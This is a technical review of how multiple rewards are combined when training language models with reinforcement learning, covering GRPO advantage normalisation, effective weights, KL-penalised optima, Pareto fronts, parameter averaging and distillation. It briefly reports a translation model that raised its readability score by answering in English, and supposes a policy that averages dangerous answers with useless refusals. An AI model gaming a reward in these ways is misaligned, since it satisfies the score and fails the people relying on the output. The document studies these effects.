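# Combining several rewards in reinforcement learning of language models: how the weights decide what is learned and how fast

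## Reward signals and the training update they feed

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something scores the action, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A pretrained model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to write the responses its developers want. Reinforcement learning only requires developers to recognise good responses, which is usually far easier than writing thousands of them.

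In each training step, the model receives a batch of prompts and writes several responses to each. A program or another model gives every response a score, called the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters so that the better-scoring responses become slightly more probable and the worse-scoring ones slightly less. The adjusted model writes the next batch of responses, and the cycle repeats for between 50 and 500 steps in most of the experiments described below. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and a sampled response a rollout.

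The source of the scores has changed over time. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) follows the history from early work on continuing and summarising text, through assistants that follow instructions, to recent training for mathematics and reasoning. In the early work, a second model trained on human preferences supplied the reward.

### Kinds of reward

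A verifiable reward is a score that a rule or program can compute. In mathematics, the training data include the correct answer to each problem, so a short script can extract the model's final answer and return 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. A script can also check whether the output has the required layout and score it the same way.

Some rules fit only one kind of task. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) describes one for tool calling, in which a language model writes a structured request to an outside program such as a search engine or a calculator. The rule compares the model's request with a reference request and gives some credit for the right tool, more for the right parameter names, and more again for the right values. A program computes this task-specific reward, so it is also verifiable, but unlike the maths check it allows partial credit.

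Many qualities can't be scored by a rule, so developers use a preference reward, which is a score from a model trained on human judgements or prompted to imitate them. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts and used a Gemini model to score each summary for quality and conciseness, each from 0 to 10. The Gemini model was given the post, a human-written summary and a rubric. Under the rubric, a summary with a significant invented fact gets 3 or 4 for quality, and one that captures the core of the post without inventing anything gets 9 or 10. Combining preference scores with rule-based ones creates additional problems.

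Developers use several rewards at once because one seldom covers everything they want. If they reward a model only for correct answers, nothing in training pushes it to be brief or to format its output so that other software can read it. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists correctness, length, format, safety and reliable tool use as requirements that a single model may have to meet at once. Large production models are already trained this way. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2's training combined rule-based outcome rewards with length penalties and a reward for keeping to one language.

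Suppose each response receives K separate scores. Each score is a reward dimension, written r_k, and the full list is the response's reward profile. A maths answer that is correct but too long might have the profile (1, 0). The update described next needs a single number per response, so the scores in the profile have to be combined before the update. Most developers use a weighted sum.

### From a score to an update

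The aim of training is to raise the average reward of the policy's responses. For a prompt x and a response y, the standard recipe for doing so, the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ writes y given x, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more probable. The parameters move in that direction if the factor r − b is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The larger the magnitude of r − b, the further they move.

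The baseline b can be any number that does not depend on the response. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because a model's probabilities sum to one and so a uniform push on every possible response cancels out, as Shen and colleagues show in a short derivation. It also makes the update much less noisy. If a judge scores every summary between 6 and 9, training without a baseline pushes up the probability of every sampled summary, including the bad ones, and only averaging over many samples separates the good summaries from the bad. With a baseline near 7.5, training pushes down the probability of the weak summaries straight away.

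The score after this correction is the advantage, A: how much better than usual a response did. Training methods differ a good deal in where they get their idea of "usual". Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the starting point for nearly all the work on combining rewards, takes it from the other responses to the same prompt. The model writes G responses, which form a rollout group, and response j gets the advantage

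$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a model writes four responses to one maths problem and only the first is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The differences from the mean are 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for each of the others, and their squares add up to 0.75. Dividing that sum by G − 1 = 3 gives a variance of 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

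(Papers differ on a detail here. Zheng and colleagues divide the squares by G − 1, as above, and the worked examples of Liu and colleagues imply the same. The formula in Qian and colleagues divides by G, which turns the four advantages into +1.73 and three times −0.58. All four numbers grow by the same factor, so the comparison between responses is unaffected.)

The advantages this formula gives a group always add up to zero, so whatever one response gains the others lose. A rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. If three of the four responses had been correct, each would have received only +0.5, and the one failure −1.5. If all four had been correct, or all four wrong, every difference from the mean would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. The standard deviation would also be zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. Dividing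 by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. Scores of 10, 0, 0, 0 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0, so a weight on a reward has no effect unless there is a second reward.

In GRPO, every token of a response (a token is a word or a piece of one) carries the same advantage. For each token, the training code computes the ratio between its probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that generated the response, then clips that ratio. With the threshold of 0.2 that Zheng and colleagues use for tool calling, a token in a good response stops adding to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a bad response stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping is a precaution, because the optimiser usually takes several steps on one batch of responses, and by the last step the model differs slightly from the one that generated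 them.

The clipping comes from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a separate value model trained to predict the expected reward at each point in a response. GRPO saves memory by omitting that model, but it requires sampling several responses to every prompt. Either method may also include a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a fixed reference model, usually the one training began with. The penalty grows as the policy's token probabilities diverge from the reference model's. He and colleagues list it as disabled in their runs.

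Subtracting the mean in the GRPO formula is uncontroversial, but dividing by the standard deviation can cause problems even with a single reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome that depends partly on chance, and rewarded them with the log-likelihood of the actual outcome. In one experiment, a language model with 4 billion parameters predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. With the division, its stated probabilities were off by 0.29 on average. Without it the error was 0.036, and with PPO it was 0.038. In a simpler simulation, ordinary GRPO drove the model to the most extreme probability available for every category of question.

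This happens because the divisor depends on which outcome occurred. Once a model leans towards high probabilities, its scores spread out more in groups where the answer was "no" than in groups where it was "yes". Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the punishment for overconfidence more than the reward for being right. Accuracy hardly changed (0.67 with the division, 0.68 without), so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage. Checking a maths answer involves no such chance, so the result probably doesn't carry over to it directly. But it shows that normalisation can change what a model learns. Some developers have dropped the division. Liu and colleagues give Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of the method, and DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples.

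### Two standard tasks

Most experiments on combining rewards use one of two set-ups.

The first is tool calling, using the data and rewards of Qian and colleagues. The roughly 4,000 training examples come from three earlier collections (2,000 from ToolACE and 1,000 each from Hammer and xLAM), and each pairs a user's request with the correct tool calls. The model must put its reasoning, its tool calls and its reply to the user in separate marked blocks. The format reward is 1 if the required blocks appear in the right order and 0 otherwise.

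The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3. A program awards points for tool names, parameter names and parameter values, finds the pairing of predicted and reference calls that yields the most points, and rescales the total:

$$r_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points possible}} - 3$$

Suppose the reference is a single tool call with two parameters. A model can earn four points: one for the tool name, one for the set of parameter names, and one for each value. If it gets everything right except one value, it earns three of the four points, and its correctness reward is 6 × 0.75 − 3 = 1.5. A complete miss gives a reward of −3. The correctness reward therefore ranges from −3 to 3, a span of six, while the format reward has a span of only one. This difference matters once the two rewards are added together.

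Researchers usually train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, which are small enough for university groups to train repeatedly. At each of 100 steps, the model generates a rollout group of four responses to each of 512 prompts, or 2,048 responses in total. Researchers then test it on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark, and report results for the Live, Non-Live and Multi-Turn categories. Small models fail nearly all the Multi-Turn cases, which are conversations, some of which lack a function or parameter that the model needs.

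The second set-up is mathematics with a length limit. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from DeepSeek's R1 family, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on about 40,000 competition problems from the DeepScaleR-Preview collection. There are again two rewards, this time each either 0 or 1. The correctness reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference, and the length reward is 1 if the response has at most 4,000 tokens. Each problem gets a group of 16 responses, more than in tool calling, and the software cuts off any response at 8,000 tokens.

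Here the rewards for accuracy and brevity conflict, because a hard maths problem may need a long chain of reasoning, whereas formatting a tool call well doesn't make it less correct. Before training, the 1.5B DeepSeek model exceeded 4,000 tokens in 35.0% of its responses on MATH, a benchmark it mostly solves, and in 91.5% on AIME 2024, a much harder exam on which it was right 29.8% of the time. The test results include both accuracy and the share of overlong responses, since a method can improve either by worsening the other. The tests also cover AMC, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

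### Why scores compare only within one paper

With shared data, shared rewards and shared models, it is tempting to line up results from different papers. For tool calling this goes badly wrong. Three papers report the accuracy of the same Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before any reinforcement learning, and again after training by GRPO on the plain sum of the two rewards:

| Paper | Test version | Live | Non-Live | Multi-Turn | Average, untrained | Average after GRPO |
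|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | BFCL-v3 | 37.89% | 15.63% | 0.12% | 17.88% | 30.18% |
| Zheng and colleagues | BFCL-v4 | 9.33% | 12.06% | 0.38% | 7.25% | 48.46% |
| He and colleagues | BFCL-v4 | 48.78% | 30.92% | 2.13% | 31.25% | 32.55% |

The untrained scores differ by a factor of more than four. Subtracting them from the trained scores doesn't make the results comparable either, because nominally the same training adds 12 points in one paper, 41 in another and barely 1 in the third.

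Part of the discrepancy comes from the version of the benchmark, and part from how the overall score is averaged. Liu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues take an equal mean of the three categories. The overall figure in He and colleagues must be weighted differently, since an equal mean of their category scores would be 27.3%.

The prompt is probably a larger factor. Zheng and colleagues tested every model, including the untrained one, with the prompt and response parser from the tool-calling training. Under that prompt, the untrained 1.5B model produced the required layout in only 0.23% of cases. Its 7.25% score may therefore reflect unfamiliar formatting more than an inability to choose tools, and much of the 41-point gain may come from learning the layout. The 3B model's results are consistent with this. It followed the layout about a third of the time before training, and the three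 papers' untrained averages for it are much closer together, between 28.55% and 34.57%.

The baseline scores agree more closely on mathematics. The untrained 1.5B DeepSeek model averages 51.7% accuracy on the five benchmarks in Liu and colleagues, while Zheng and colleagues report 48.9%. Their figures for the other two models are also lower, by three to four points. Many of the differences between competing methods are smaller than these gaps. The amount of training also differs. Liu and colleagues trained for 500 steps, while the main comparison in Zheng and colleagues is at step 50, when some methods are still learning to keep within the limit.

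A difference in results between two methods is usable evidence only if one team trained and tested both in the same way. Zheng and colleagues, for example, reimplemented the rival methods in their own training code, changed only the rule for combining rewards, and averaged their main tool-calling results over five training runs.

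## Where a weighted sum of rewards ends up

If training on a weighted sum of rewards continued until the policy could improve no further, the final policy would depend on the weights, the KL penalty and the starting model. An exact formula gives this final policy and shows when the weights change it and when they change only the course of training. The formula does not cover how quickly a model learns each behaviour, which later sections discuss.

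### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers multiply each reward r_k by an aggregation weight w_k and add the results. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a prompt x is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average weighted reward of the policy's responses. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of each unit of it. The maximum is at

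$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability to zero. If R(y) is the weighted sum of rewards, then R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every response. Solving for π(y) shows that it is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this maximum is unique.

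*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. With several rewards, the exponential of the sum is a product, so each reward multiplies a response's probability by its own factor, exp(w_k r_k/β). A response with zero probability under the reference model therefore keeps zero probability, however high its reward. Only the ratio of the weights to β matters, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β.

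The formula applies to both preference rewards and verifiable rewards, but *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that practical methods such as GRPO and PPO with a KL penalty only approximate this objective. GRPO, for example, divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the reward separately for each prompt and in effect gives each prompt a different β.

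In this example, a maths prompt has a correctness reward and a length reward, each 0 or 1, and β = 0.5. With weights of (1, 1), earning one reward multiplies a response's probability by e² ≈ 7.4, and earning both multiplies it by e⁴ ≈ 54.6. Multiplying the starting shares by these factors and dividing by the total gives the fourth column below. The last column repeats the calculation with a length weight of 0.25.

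| Response | Profile | Reference model | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | (1, 0) | 40% | 27% | 61% |
| Wrong, short | (0, 1) | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Correct, short | (1, 1) | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong, long | (0, 0) | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| **All correct** | | 50% | 78% | 86% |
| **All short** | | 40% | 71% | 35% |

With the lower length weight (0.25), the final model produces short responses less often than the reference model (35% against 40%), even though training rewarded short responses. Most of the reference model's correct responses were long, so rewarding correctness also favours long responses, and the length weight is too small to cancel that effect. With no length reward, the share of short responses would have fallen to 25%.

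With weights (1, 0.25), shrinking the penalty raises the share of correct, short responses from 25% at β = 0.5 to 75% at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.05. With weights (1, 1), the share is already above 99.9% at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, every pair of positive weights leads to the same model, because a correct, short response has the highest score under all of them.

That depends on a correct, short response being available. The model may be unable to solve a hard competition problem within the limit. Without the row for correct, short responses in the table, the larger weight decides the outcome as β goes to 0, and the model ends up either always correct and long or always wrong and short. With equal weights the two responses tie, and the model keeps them in their original proportion of 40 to 30, or 57% and 43%. So the weights affect the end point only if the rewards conflict or the KL penalty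 is strong enough to keep the policy from fully maximizing the weighted sum. In runs without the penalty, such as those of He and colleagues, the weights affect the end point only if the rewards conflict.

### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

When rewards conflict, there is a set of best outcomes rather than a single one. This set, called the Pareto front, contains every outcome where one reward can't be raised without lowering another. If one model gives correct answers 80% of the time and short answers 50% of the time, and a second gives correct answers 75% of the time and short answers 45% of the time, the second is not on the front because the first is better on both.

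It would be convenient if varying the weights could reach every point on the front. Suppose, though, that training can produce only three models:

| Model | Correct | Short |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 90% |
| C | 40% | 40% |

C is on the front, since A is worse on length and B is worse on correctness. If correctness has weight w and length has weight 1 − w, C scores 0.4 for every w, while A scores 0.1 + 0.8w and B scores 0.9 − 0.8w. The higher of A's and B's scores is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes C the best. If C had been 60% correct and 60% short, it would have had the highest score for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

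The difference is that with C at 40% and 40%, the front bends inward, below the straight line from A to B. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, explain the general result geometrically. On a plot of the two rewards, all outcomes with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. Maximising the score means moving that line outward until it touches the last attainable outcome, which is never inside an inward bend. They credit the result to the literature on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in particular Roijers and colleagues (2013) and Hayes and colleagues (2022), and give it as one of their reasons for changing the weights during training.

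Mixing policies fills the dent in average scores. A developer who sends half of all prompts to A and half to B gets 50% correct and 50% short, which beats C on both. Other proportions reach the other points on the line between A and B. In principle, a single language model could do the same, because it samples its responses and so could answer like A half the time and like B the other half. Inward bends must therefore come from the limits of the network or its training. Lu and colleagues point to the highly non-linear relation between a model's parameters and its average rewards, which makes such bends possible but doesn't show how common they are.

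Mixing does not help if every response has to be acceptable. With rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, a policy could get a good average by giving helpful but dangerous answers half the time and useless refusals the other half. The weights are also a poor way to choose a mixture, because at w = 0.5, A, B and all their mixtures score 0.5, and the slightest change in w makes either A or B the single best option. A KL penalty makes this switch gradual, and an explicit limit on one of the rewards can select a particular mixture.

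### Averaging models trained on single rewards

If a small change in the weights can produce a very different model, a developer who doesn't yet know which trade-off users will want has to train many models, one for each weighting. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a cheaper method. They trained one model per reward, all from the same pretrained model, and then averaged the parameters:

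$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

The developer can try as many values of λ as needed on a set of validation prompts, with no further training.

Averaging the parameters of two good models could produce a useless one, because a network's output is a non-linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on an empirical regularity called linear mode connectivity. In their version, the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the average of the specialists' scores. They expect this to hold for models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, because their parameters stay close together. It fails for networks trained from scratch.

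The formula for the optimum suggests why the averaged models might end up near those trained on the weighted sum. If each specialist has reached its own KL-penalised optimum, averaging their log-probabilities with coefficients λ_i and renormalising gives exactly the optimum for the rewards weighted by λ_i. For small parameter changes, a model's log-probabilities change roughly linearly with its parameters, so averaging the parameters has approximately the same effect.

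In the maths example, 88% of the correctness specialist's responses would be correct and 25% would be short. For the length specialist, the figures would be 32% and 83%. Choosing between the two specialists at random for each prompt gives 60% correct and 54% short. Averaging their log-probabilities does better on both, with 64% correct and 55% short, because it favours the correct, short responses that both specialists make more likely.

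Rame and colleagues ran their main language experiments on LLaMA-7B, trained with PPO. They compared the front traced by averaging two specialists with the front from separate weighted-sum runs, and measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. Averaging matched the weighted sum without clearly beating it. On Reuters news summaries, with one reward model for completeness and one for factuality, the weighted-sum runs did better (0.340 against 0.367). On Reddit summaries, averaging was slightly ahead (1.176 against 1.186), and on image captions the two tied at 0.140.

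Averaging parameters also doesn't remove a real conflict between rewards. Rame and colleagues trained an image model to locate objects, with separate rewards for small, medium and large ones. An equal average of the three specialists, each trained on one reward, performed only as well as the model they started from, and a model trained on the weighted sum did about as badly. In captioning, running both specialists and averaging their predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, but it doubles the computation for every response.

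Averaging becomes riskier as the specialists drift apart, which is most likely when their rewards conflict. In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) limit the drift by merging during training. Each specialist takes m steps on its own reward, then the procedure averages all the specialists, and each continues from the average. At m = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum, because averaging one gradient step per reward is the same as taking one step on the averaged reward. When m equals the full length of training, the method is the same as rewarded soups.

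They tested intermediate values on three tasks with three equally weighted rewards each. The scores below are averages on each task's own scale:

| Task | Training method | Weighted sum | Rewarded soups | Iterative merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing small molecules | PPO | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| Designing DNA sequences | PPO | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Designing DNA sequences | RLOO | 0.579 | 0.581 | 0.583 |
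| Summarising Reddit posts | PPO | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

Iterative merging has the highest average every time, but the evidence for it is weaker than those averages suggest. The results have no error bars. On DNA, its lead nearly disappears when PPO is replaced with RLOO, which, like GRPO, needs no value model. On summaries, both merging methods allowed the best of seven merged models to be selected, an advantage the weighted-sum run didn't have. The molecules from iterative merging had a higher average than those from rewarded soups but scored less evenly across the three rewards.

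The theory gives little support for an intermediate m either. Ghari and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error, but they assume convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Unless merges are very rare, the bound is tightest at m = 1. They note that a tighter bound need not mean a better model in practice.

### Distilling specialists into one model

A third approach trains a new model to reproduce the specialists' combined predictions. *SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) first trains one teacher per reward from the same base model. It uses per-reward normalisation (GDPO), which puts the rewards on a common scale within each rollout group before adding them. For tool calling, the accuracy teacher is trained with weights of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on format, and the format teacher with the reverse.

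A student model, also starting from the base, then generates its own responses. At every token, each teacher supplies its 16 most probable next tokens, and the training code averages the two teachers' probabilities to give the student a target to match. Wang and colleagues use a form of the KL divergence that heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to a token that is likely under either teacher. This matters because the format teacher's predictions are confident on the markers around a tool call, while the accuracy teacher's are confident on the arguments inside it.

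Imitation alone would stop at the teachers' average, so the student also trains on the original rewards with equal weights. Wang and colleagues tested how much this helps on Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two teachers scored 5.500 and 5.522 overall. A student that only imitated them scored 5.544, and one that also trained on the rewards scored 5.639. Training on the rewards alone gave 5.498.

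Here the rewards do conflict, since each teacher's score rose on its own reward and fell on the other. The full method scored highest on the 3B and 7B Qwen models. On Llama-3.2-3B it came second, with 5.590 against 5.605 for GD²PO, a method that discards responses on which the rewards disagree. The same reward models were used for training and testing, so the gains show that the method optimises those rewards better, but may not carry over to human judgements.

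The approaches differ most in what they cost and in how easily a developer can change the trade-off later:

| Approach | Training for K rewards | Changing the trade-off later |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One run per weighting | Train again |
| Rewarded soups | K runs, one per reward | Average the parameters again |
| Iterative merging | K models side by side | Train again, apart from the last merge |
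| SMOPD | K teachers, then a student | Distil again from the same teachers |

A developer who already knows the right weights needs only one weighted-sum run. With two rewards, rewarded soups takes two runs and SMOPD takes three, and both SMOPD teachers have to process the student's responses during the third.

In Wang and colleagues' main tool-calling result, Qwen2.5-1.5B formatted 97.5% of its responses correctly with SMOPD, against 8.8% with GDPO at equal weights. The test has only 80 prompts, so these rates correspond to 78 and 7 correct responses. The format teacher alone also reached 97.5%, with a slightly higher combined reward than the SMOPD student (2.746 against 2.740), so a single run with different weights would have been enough for this result. The student did better on API-Bank, a separate tool-use benchmark, with 87.1% against 80.2% for the format teacher and 83.6% for GDPO.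 On BFCL it scored lower than GDPO, with 70.7% against 72.6%. On the 3B model, plain summed-reward GRPO had a higher combined reward than SMOPD (2.758 against 2.738).

Training of the 1.5B model also stopped far from its end point. The format teacher's accuracy reward was 1.771, slightly above the equal-weight run's 1.761, so formatting calls properly did not reduce accuracy. Without a strong KL penalty, any positive weights should therefore eventually lead to calls that are both accurate and well formatted. But after 150 steps, the equal-weight run still got the format wrong more than nine times out of ten. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the format reward, which was usually the same for every response in a group and so gave the model little to learn from. With equal weights, the 3B model got the format right 97.5% of the time after 100 steps.

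## Adding raw rewards: what a weight does in one update

The arithmetic of a single update shows why two rewards with equal weights can have very unequal effects on what a model learns.

Most developers combine rewards before they compute advantages. This method, summed-reward GRPO, treats the weighted total as the only reward. Liu and colleagues reproduce its code from TRL, an open-source training library. The code multiplies each of a response's K scores by its aggregation weight and adds the results, giving the total R_j = Σ_k w_k r_{k,j} for response j. It then applies the usual GRPO formula to the totals in each rollout group, adding 0.0001 to the standard deviation.

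The result is the advantage A_j. From here on, it is the only information the training code uses about the response's quality, and the individual scores can't be recovered from it because they were added together.

### The effective weight

Let σ_k be the standard deviation of reward k within the group, and let A_{k,j} be the advantage response j would have if reward k were the only one. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so a response's distance from the mean total splits into one part per reward:

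$$R_j-\text{mean}(R)=\sum_k w_k\big(r_{k,j}-\text{mean}(r_k)\big)=\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\,A_{k,j}$$

Dividing both sides by σ_sum, the standard deviation of the totals, gives

$$A_j=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\,A_{k,j}}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}$$

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) prove this identity in *DVAO* while developing their own method. Because every A_k has the same spread and σ_sum divides all the rewards equally, a reward's influence on the update depends on w_kσ_k, its effective weight.

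Take a tool-calling prompt whose reference call has a single parameter, so that a response can earn three points. Two of the four responses get everything right, for a correctness reward of 3. The other two get only the tool name right, for a reward of −1. All four are 2 away from the mean of 1, so correctness has a spread of 2. One of the two poor calls is the only response in the required layout, which gives format a spread of 0.43. (These spreads divide the squares by G, as Jiang and colleagues do.)

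| Response | Correctness | Format | Advantage, weights (1, 1) | Advantage, weights (1, 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | +0.98 | +0.46 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | +0.98 | +0.46 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.70 | +0.79 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −1.26 | −1.72 |

At equal weights, correctness has about 4.6 times as much influence on the update as format, and the update makes the only well-formatted response less likely. The format reward only raises that response's advantage to −0.70, compared with −1.26 for response 4. Raising the format weight to 4.6 gives the two rewards equal influence, but the well-formatted response then gains the most even though its tool call is wrong. Changing the weights can't reinforce a correct, well-formatted response if the group doesn't contain one.

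The effective weight changes from prompt to prompt, although the stated weight is fixed. If a share p of the group earns a 0-or-1 reward, its spread is √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at 0.5 when half the responses earn it and falls to zero when all or none do. The correctness reward for tool calling can have a spread of up to 3. And if only one reward varies in a group, its weight cancels, because σ_sum is then just w_kσ_k. A format reward with a weight of 0.01 has full control of any group in which the responses tie on correctness. (This will matter below.)

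Multiplying all the weights by one constant multiplies the top and bottom of the identity by that constant, so the advantage stays the same. The 0.0001 in the code makes this slightly inexact, which matters only when the weights are very small. For example, if the totals have a spread of only 0.001, the 0.0001 shrinks every advantage by about 9%. Under the exact KL-penalised objective, doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β, but in summed-reward GRPO a developer has to change β itself to get that effect.

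### Scale as a hidden weight

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes that multiplying a reward by a positive factor leaves its own normalised advantage A_k unchanged. It does multiply σ_k by that factor, so tripling a reward's range has the same effect as tripling its weight. A developer who chooses a reward's scale is therefore also choosing part of its effective weight.

Qian and colleagues tested this with their tool-calling rewards. They shrank the range of the correctness reward from [−3, 3] to [−1, 1] and left the format reward unchanged, which amounts to cutting the weight on correctness to a third. Overall accuracy on BFCL fell from 46.20% to 39.47% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 52.98% to 51.76% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 44.10% to 42.47% for Llama-3.2-3B.

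The small model got worse mainly at recognising when none of the available tools suited the request. It recognised this in only 16.44% of such cases, against 56.44% with the larger scale. It still wrote calls about as well in the Non-Live tests of call structure (78.56% against 77.96%). Qian and colleagues conclude that correctness should have the larger scale, but the drops for the two 3B models are small and the results have no error bars.

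The same effect can arise without anyone choosing a scale. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate English into Japanese, using the plain sum of two scores as the reward. BLEURT measures how well a translation preserves the meaning of a reference translation, and jReadability measures how easy the Japanese is to read. In their training curves for the Sarashina model, jReadability varied more within groups than BLEURT did.

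Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose the trained model's translations over the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. One of the trained model's outputs was in English and scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. Sarashina also gained readability and lost accuracy, but the judge chose its translations over those of its untrained version 66.0% of the time.

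A reward's large spread may also come from noise. In a simulation, Ichihara and colleagues gave a small network 50 actions to choose from and three rewards that all favoured the same actions. One reward was swamped by random noise with a standard deviation of 10, while the cleanest had noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1. GRPO improved the cleaner rewards slowly or not at all. A judge whose scores vary at random therefore gets a larger effective weight than an equally good judge with steady scores.

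### Rewards that rise and fall together

Effective weights measure how strongly each reward pulls, but the pulls may help or hinder each other. In the tool-calling example, the well-formatted response had a bad call, so correctness pulled against format. Ichihara and colleagues give a formula for the net effect on each reward, here with equal weights:

$$\text{Corr}(r_k,A)=\frac{\sigma_k^2+\sum_{l\neq k}\text{Cov}(r_k,r_l)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma_{\text{sum}}}$$

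The covariance is positive if responses that score well on one reward tend to score well on the other. If the correlation on the left is positive, the update favours responses that earn reward k.

For two uncorrelated rewards with spreads of 1 and 5, the formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the update follows the second reward almost exclusively. The formula gives −0.40 for the format reward in the example. If response 1 had been well formatted, the correlation would have been +0.70, or +0.58 even with a format weight of zero. A model can therefore learn a format whose reward has almost no effective weight if its good responses happen to use that format, or unlearn it if they don't.

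The covariances also enter σ_sum, and so affect the size of every advantage in the group:

$$\sigma_{\text{sum}}^2=\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2+2\sum_{k<l}w_kw_l\,\text{Cov}(r_k,r_l)$$

Each covariance is the correlation multiplied by both spreads, so scale distorts this term too. A correlation of 0.1 between rewards with spreads of 5 and 1 gives a covariance of 0.5, while a correlation of 0.9 between two rewards with spreads of 0.5 gives only about 0.23. *CorrGRPO* (2026) reports a test with three rewards in which a weak correlation involving the large-scale reward affected GRPO's advantage more than a strong correlation between the other two.

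### Distinctions that disappear

Liu and colleagues make a different objection, that summed-reward GRPO gives the same advantages to groups that should be treated differently. In their smallest example, a model writes two responses and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, so every total is 0, 1 or 2. Totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of (−0.71, +0.71). They argue that (0, 2) should give a stronger signal than (0, 1), because the better response earned both rewards instead of one.

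The division by the standard deviation causes this loss of information, not the addition, since a single reward with possible values of 0, 1 and 2 would lose the same information. A group of two responses is the extreme case, because normalising two numbers preserves only which one is larger. With four responses and totals of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1.31, +0.26, −0.78 and −0.78, so the response that earned both rewards keeps its lead over the one that earned one. Normalising always removes the overall size of the gaps within a group, so they can't be compared with the gaps in another group.

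Liu and colleagues measure this loss by counting how many different sets of advantages are possible as the number of responses or rewards grows. Summed-reward GRPO has far fewer than GDPO, the method they propose to fix this. But more distinct values aren't necessarily more useful, since adding random noise to the rewards would also raise the count. Liu and colleagues also suggest that inaccurate advantages can destabilise training, and point to a maths run in which correctness began to fall after about 400 steps. That run shows a problem with summed-reward GRPO, but it doesn't establish that inaccurate advantages were the cause.

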